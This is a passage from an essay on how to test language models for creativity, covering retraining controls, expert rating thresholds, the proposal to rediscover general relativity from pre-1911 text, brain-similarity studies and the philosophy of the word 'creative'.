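Retraining needs a control, because a model that writes good sonnets after reading 200 of them may have recovered an old ability or learned a new one. The control would be a model of the same size, with the same post-training, whose original training data contained no sonnets. If $n$ is the number of examples each model needs to reach a given standard, the saving is

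$$S = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{tuned}}}{n_{\text{control}}}$$

If the tuned model needs 200 examples and the control needs 5,000, the saving is 0.96, and most of the ability must have survived in the tuned model's weights. If the tuned model needs 4,800, the saving is only 0.04. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own memory in a similar way in the 1880s, by timing how much faster he could relearn a list he had forgotten. Ordinary users can't use an ability that only retraining can restore, but a high saving would mean that developers could restore it with few examples.

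This control would also show whether the books in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment taught GPT-4o a new skill or released an old one.

Existing results cover parts of this test. Karouzos and colleagues turned off their models' written reasoning, which made stories slightly more varied but did not help in general. The broader training that produced the Instruct version of Olmo 3 worked better, recovering a median of 40% of the variety lost at the reasoning version's imitation stage. But that training was not brief, since it used about 2.2 million examples, and there was no control.

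*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows how training on some problems can make a model worse at finding answers to others. It compares reinforcement learning with taking more samples from the starting model. Reinforcement learning solved questions faster at first, but eventually solved fewer with the same number of samples. This should not have happened if learning about one question had no effect on the others. Practice on the solved questions probably made the model's attempts at the unsolved ones less varied. The comparison doesn't show how hard such a loss would be to reverse.

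### How good does the work have to be?

The dispute over quality needs expert readers who don't know which model wrote what. They should rate a random sample of outputs as well as the best ones, because the two can give opposite verdicts. Suppose experts rate stories out of 10, and the ratings follow a bell curve. The base model's stories average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, and the tuned model's average 6 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The share of stories that pass depends on the pass mark:

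| Pass mark | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 89% |
| 7 | 7% | 11% |
| 8 | 2.3% | 0.6% |

The tuned model does better at pass marks below about 7.3, and the base model does better above that. The result also depends on how many stories someone reads. The best of ten would score about 7.1 on average for the base model and 7.2 for the tuned model, but the best of a hundred would score about 9.0 and 8.0. The tuned model is therefore better for someone who wants one decent story, while an editor with time to read a hundred would do better with the base model. These numbers are invented, and with real ratings one model might lead at every pass mark. Plotting the share of each model's stories that pass at each mark would show whether that happens.

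Repeats should count only once, as they did in Shypula and colleagues' measure. Karouzos and colleagues' results on checkable tasks suggest the answer will vary by task. On one set of short programming problems, less than 10% of the loss in variety remained when they looked only at correct programs, so post-training had mostly removed mistakes. On instructions with strict format requirements, 83% of the loss remained among correct answers.

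Chakrabarty and Dhillon's blind contest is a good template for testing fiction because its judges were trained writers, but it did not include a base model. West and Potts included one, but crowd workers judged its poems.

### Skill without a human editor

Pearson and colleagues define creativity as an ability, so one brilliant poem is weak evidence of it. A better test would give the model a hundred new briefs, take only its first answer to each, and count how many answers meet the standard. Pass@k would be the wrong score because it gives full credit for a brief if any one of k answers succeeds.

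A second part of the test would add an obstacle. For example, the tester could forbid ghosts halfway through a ghost story. For the control stories, the tester would give the model the same rule at the start. If experts rate the interrupted stories about as highly as the control stories, the model can adapt. If it writes one sentence to remove the ghost and then continues as if nothing had changed, its ability is narrower than its usual stories suggest.

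The third part would test judgement. The model writes ten answers to each brief, then sees them in random order and chooses the best. By chance it would agree with the experts' favourite on about ten of a hundred briefs. It would reach 20 or more by luck only about once in 500 tests. A more informative score uses the experts' ratings:

$$G = \frac{\text{rating of the chosen answer} - \text{average rating}}{\text{best rating} - \text{average rating}}$$

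Random choice gives an average $G$ of 0, and perfect choice gives 1. If a model's answers average 5, the best scores 8, and the model picks one that scores 6.5, $G$ is 0.5. This part of the test bears directly on Gaut's requirement that a creator be able to evaluate the work. It would also separate the model's contribution from that of a reader who picks out the best poem. Tohar and colleagues' poetry workshop did not test the model's own judgment, because experts supplied the criticism.

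### Rediscovering relativity

Franceschelli and Musolesi think that testing for transformational creativity may be impossible. They distinguish looking between known examples, looking beyond them, and leaving the dimensions in which they lie. To test for the last kind, someone must first design the larger space, which is itself a highly creative task. But scientists have already made some changes of this kind, so researchers can avoid the problem by training a model only on texts from before a discovery and checking whether it makes the same discovery.

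Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a test in New Delhi in February 2026 in which developers would train a model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein reached in 1915 (张, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*). Hassabis meant this as a test of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the news report *DeepMind CEO* quotes the proposal's conclusion: "If that is possible, that would be AGI." *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing more generally whether AI systems can independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs.

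According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a current model to forget everything after a date such as 1911 does not reliably remove its later knowledge, especially when that knowledge has only a causal link to the question. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old texts. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931.

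The results so far are mostly failures. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900 and described to it phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. 张 reports that the model once suggested light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it usually just imitated the language of old physics books. Hla also gave the model the thought experiment about a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity. That is a large hint, so a success would have been less impressive than Einstein's.

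These failures are poor evidence of what language models could ever do, because the models tested are weak. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text some example programs in Python, a language from 1991, and allowed 100 attempts at each new problem. The only correct programs were one-liners or small changes to the examples. In the best case, the model turned a function that encodes a cipher into one that decodes it by changing a plus to a minus. A model this weak would probably not discover relativity even if language models could do so in principle.

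Levine and colleagues trained a second model with the same design as talkie on modern web text, and this model could serve as a useful control here too. If it still can't follow the derivation after being trained on text about general relativity, talkie's failure to invent the theory is uninformative.

A success would be hard to trust because later facts get into the training data through wrongly dated texts, modern introductions and scanning errors. Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws, and 张 reports that it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) offers a check based on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A model should assign lower probability to descriptions of events that happened after its cutoff, and the probability assigned by the old-text models does begin to fall around that date.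 But this is an average, so one stray page about relativity could spoil Hassabis's test without noticeably changing it.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, predicts that the test will fail. Zahavy distinguishes deduction, which applies a rule to a case, from induction, which infers a rule from many cases, and abduction, which invents a hypothesis to explain something. Zahavy argues that Einstein needed abduction, because he had too little data for induction and deduction can't supply its own premises, and that language models are "structurally incapable" of abduction. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes giving AI a simulated physical world as a substitute for sensory experience. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) makes a related argument from Max Planck's work of 1900, suggesting that some discoveries change the space of possible explanations.

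The argument shows that Einstein did something other than summarise data, but it is less convincing about what models can't do. Texts from before 1911 contained the geometry of curved spaces and Ernst Mach's criticisms of Newton, so part of the leap could have come from combining ideas already in print. A model that succeeded would refute Zahavy, but a sceptic could then say that general relativity must have been a combination all along. To prevent this, both sides would have to agree beforehand on which discoveries count as transformational.

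*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests another test, in which AI systems look for simple laws in artificial worlds. Nobody has written about those laws, so they can't leak into the training data, and researchers can make as many worlds as they like. 张 reports a roughly similar experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits but produced a different, wrong law for each system. If AI systems succeeded in artificial worlds but failed in real physics, that would suggest that the remaining laws of nature are too complicated, or too hard to test, for people or machines to find easily.

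Models trained only on text from before a given date could also show whether AI can choose good problems. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) judges the astronomy questions a system proposes by what scientists later did. It controls which documents the system can look up, but acknowledges that the model's training data may include the later history. A date-limited model would reduce that risk.

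Researchers could study the effect of alignment, which none of this yet addresses, by giving the same problems to talkie's base model and to the version trained for conversation.

### Comparing models with brains

People who judge creativity by its process want to know what happens inside the model. In *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026) compared 20 language models with brain scans of 162 people, after excluding eight others. Each person had thought of original uses for everyday objects and, as a control, the objects' typical characteristics.

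The researchers could not compare neurons with a model's internal numbers directly, so they compared patterns of similarity. For every pair of objects, they calculated how much a person's brain activity differed between the two, and how much the model's internal activity differed. They then checked whether the pairs came in a similar order:

$$\text{similarity to the brain} = \text{rank correlation}\bigl(d_{\text{brain}}(i,j),\; d_{\text{model}}(i,j)\bigr)$$

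With 23 objects, about the average for each person and task, there are 253 pairs. The correlation rises if a kite and an umbrella produce similar activity in both the brain and the model, and a kite and a brick produce different activity in both.

They focused on the default mode network, a group of brain regions that researchers associate with creative thought. Before the models began to answer, a model's similarity to this network rose with its size (a correlation of 0.55) and its score on the uses task (0.52). The two correlations came from different ways of summarising a model's activity, and each was weaker with the other method. Both also weakened once the models had answered. Neither appeared in the control task or in a brain network that deals mainly with movement, which is the best evidence that the result is related to creative thinking.

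But in most comparisons, the overall similarity was about the same in the creative task and the control task. The method may therefore mostly detect that people and models know similar things about objects, which would not show that they come up with ideas in the same way.

Ismayilzada and colleagues also compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B. After answering, a version trained for creativity resembled the brain activity behind people's more creative ideas but not their less creative ones. A version trained on long reasoning was negatively related to the activity behind the more creative ideas. The researchers suggest that training on reasoning may make models less like people having creative ideas. But "more creative" meant an average rating of at least 2 out of 5, so many of those ideas may have been ordinary. The other cutoffs they tried, 1.75 and 2.25, gave mostly the same pattern.

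Even a perfect match between a model and brain activity would settle little about whether the model is creative. A system could resemble no brain and still be creative, if creativity is an ability to produce new and valuable things. If creativity requires conscious intention, the match would have to involve whatever makes brain activity conscious, which this method doesn't measure.

### Dropping the word "creative"

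Some of the disagreement would remain even if every experiment worked perfectly, because it is about what "creativity" means. In a 2011 paper, "Verbal Disputes", the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a way to find out how much of a disagreement is about a word. Both sides try to state their disagreement without using the disputed word. If they can't find anything to disagree about, the dispute was only verbal.

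Part of the dispute between Mohammadi and Shypula and colleagues was only about the word "creative". Without that word, Mohammadi says that a chat model's outputs are more alike than its base model's, and Shypula and colleagues say that tuned models write more distinct working programs. Both can be true. Mohammadi also claims that the chat model is incapable of varied output. That claim doesn't depend on the word "creative", and the recovery tests can check claims of this kind.

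The dispute about intention shrinks in the same way. Pearson and colleagues and Runco all think that generative AI has no conscious intentions but can make new and useful things. If they could say only that, they would have little left to argue about except whether such things deserve a different kind of appreciation. Helliwell and the critics disagree partly over the word "agency", which we can ban too. A model's behaviour could be directed at goals that the model does not consciously represent, so both sides could be right.

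Whether a model has conscious intentions is a factual question, but none of the behavioural tests above answers it. A model might keep its variety after safety training, impress experts, cope with obstacles, pick out its own best stories and rediscover relativity. Someone who thinks creativity requires conscious intention could still say that the model did all this unconsciously. Failing the tests would not show that a model lacks conscious intentions either, since most people have them but could not discover relativity.

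We can express this with Bayes' rule. Let $C$ mean that the model has conscious intentions, and let $R$ be its test results:

$$\frac{P(C\mid R)}{P(\text{not }C\mid R)} = \frac{P(R\mid C)}{P(R\mid \text{not }C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}$$

If an unconscious system would be just as likely as a conscious one to get these results, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the results should not change anyone's mind. They would matter only to someone who claimed that, say, no unconscious system could adapt its plans to an obstacle, and who would then have to count a model's success as evidence of consciousness. Defenders of the intention requirement can avoid this by making no such claim, but then they can't use a model's failures as evidence that it lacks intentions.

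We reasonably infer people's intentions from their behaviour, because we know from our own experience that planning a story usually involves meaning to write one. A language model learned from the writing of people who had intentions, so it could produce the same signs of intention without having any.

### Choosing a concept for a purpose

If evidence can't show which meaning of "creative" is right, people could choose the one that serves their purpose. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described how zoologists did this with "fish". The everyday word once covered whales, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept because they could make more useful generalisations with it. Sally Haslanger has argued that philosophers should also ask what we want a concept for.

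People use the word "creative" for different purposes. A publisher looking for a manuscript can judge the product alone. A researcher who uses a model to simulate a thousand customers needs variety, and a historian of mathematics wants to know what nobody had proved before. A prize committee has to decide who deserves credit, so it has good reason to care about agency. They could all use different concepts of creativity without contradicting each other, as long as they said which one they meant.

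The usual objection, which P. F. Strawson raised against Carnap, is that redefining a word changes the subject. Telling someone that a model is creative under a definition convenient for publishers doesn't answer whether it is creative in the way a poet is. The word may also still sound like praise under its new definition. A company could truthfully advertise a model as "creative" in the product sense and leave customers thinking it has something in common with a poet like Emily Brontë. Companies that sell models also have an interest in which definition people choose.

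Pearson and colleagues, who want a theory to fit usage, could reply that people have already changed what "creative" means by applying it to AI. But Pearson and colleagues also discuss an example from Paul and Stokes, who think we would take it as nonsense if someone called a sunset creative. A theory that follows usage has to explain why people might resist the word for a sunset but accept it for a model. This may be partly because they wrongly think the model has intentions, in which case following their usage would build that mistake into the concept.

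The objection matters most to people who want to know what models are like inside, because a more convenient definition doesn't answer their question. It matters less in arguments about alignment, where people usually want to know whether a finished model will still give them fresh ideas. They can ask that without using the word "creative".
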